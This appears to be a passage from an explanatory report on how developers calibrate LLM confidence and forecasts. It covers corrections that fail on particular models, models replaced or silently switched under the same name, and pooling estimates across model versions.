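A correction that works on most models may still fail badly on a new one. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a program that monitors an AI agent as it writes code and predicts whether the agent will succeed. Cao tested the program on ten agents, each time training it without data from the agent being tested. The program's calibration error typically differed by 2 to 4 percentage points between agents. But its probability of success for GPT-5 mini was about 14 points too high, and its probability of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 11 points too high. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the tasks and the other agents used in training.

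Other evidence is mixed, and none of it concerns world events. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a learned correction for a model's confidence carried over well between stages of the same training, but less consistently to models trained by another method. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used 40 examples to translate scores between old and new versions of judge models, which helped modestly for Qwen but did harm for Gemma. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a prompt that improved calibration made older models less accurate, but not the newest leading ones.

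A developer also can't assume that a newer model needs less correction. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent models but had the worst Brier score of all the models tested, 0.367.

A model may be replaced before a developer can finish testing its correction. Suppose a model comes out in January, and a developer asks it several hundred questions that take three months to resolve. The developer can fit a correction curve in April and test it on a second batch of questions that resolves in July. If a new version replaces the model in June, the test results will apply to a model that is no longer in use. The old questions may not give a fair test of the new version, because it has a later training cutoff and its training data may include the answers.

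The replacement can also happen without the developer noticing. Fezzi queried a Gemini model twice within about a week, using the same model name, but Google had switched that name to a newer version between the two runs. The AUC rose from 0.815 to 0.868. A test should therefore record the exact model version used as well as the requested name.

Using questions that resolve within days shortens the wait, but a correction that works on them may not suit forecasts a year ahead. Another option is to combine the new version's record with those of earlier versions. Suppose the slopes for a company's past models averaged 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the first 34 resolved questions for a new version give an estimated slope of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.26. Weighting each figure by its precision gives 0.69, and the new version's own record counts for more as further questions resolve.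 This works only if the new version resembles the old ones, and a few dozen outcomes are not enough to show whether it does.
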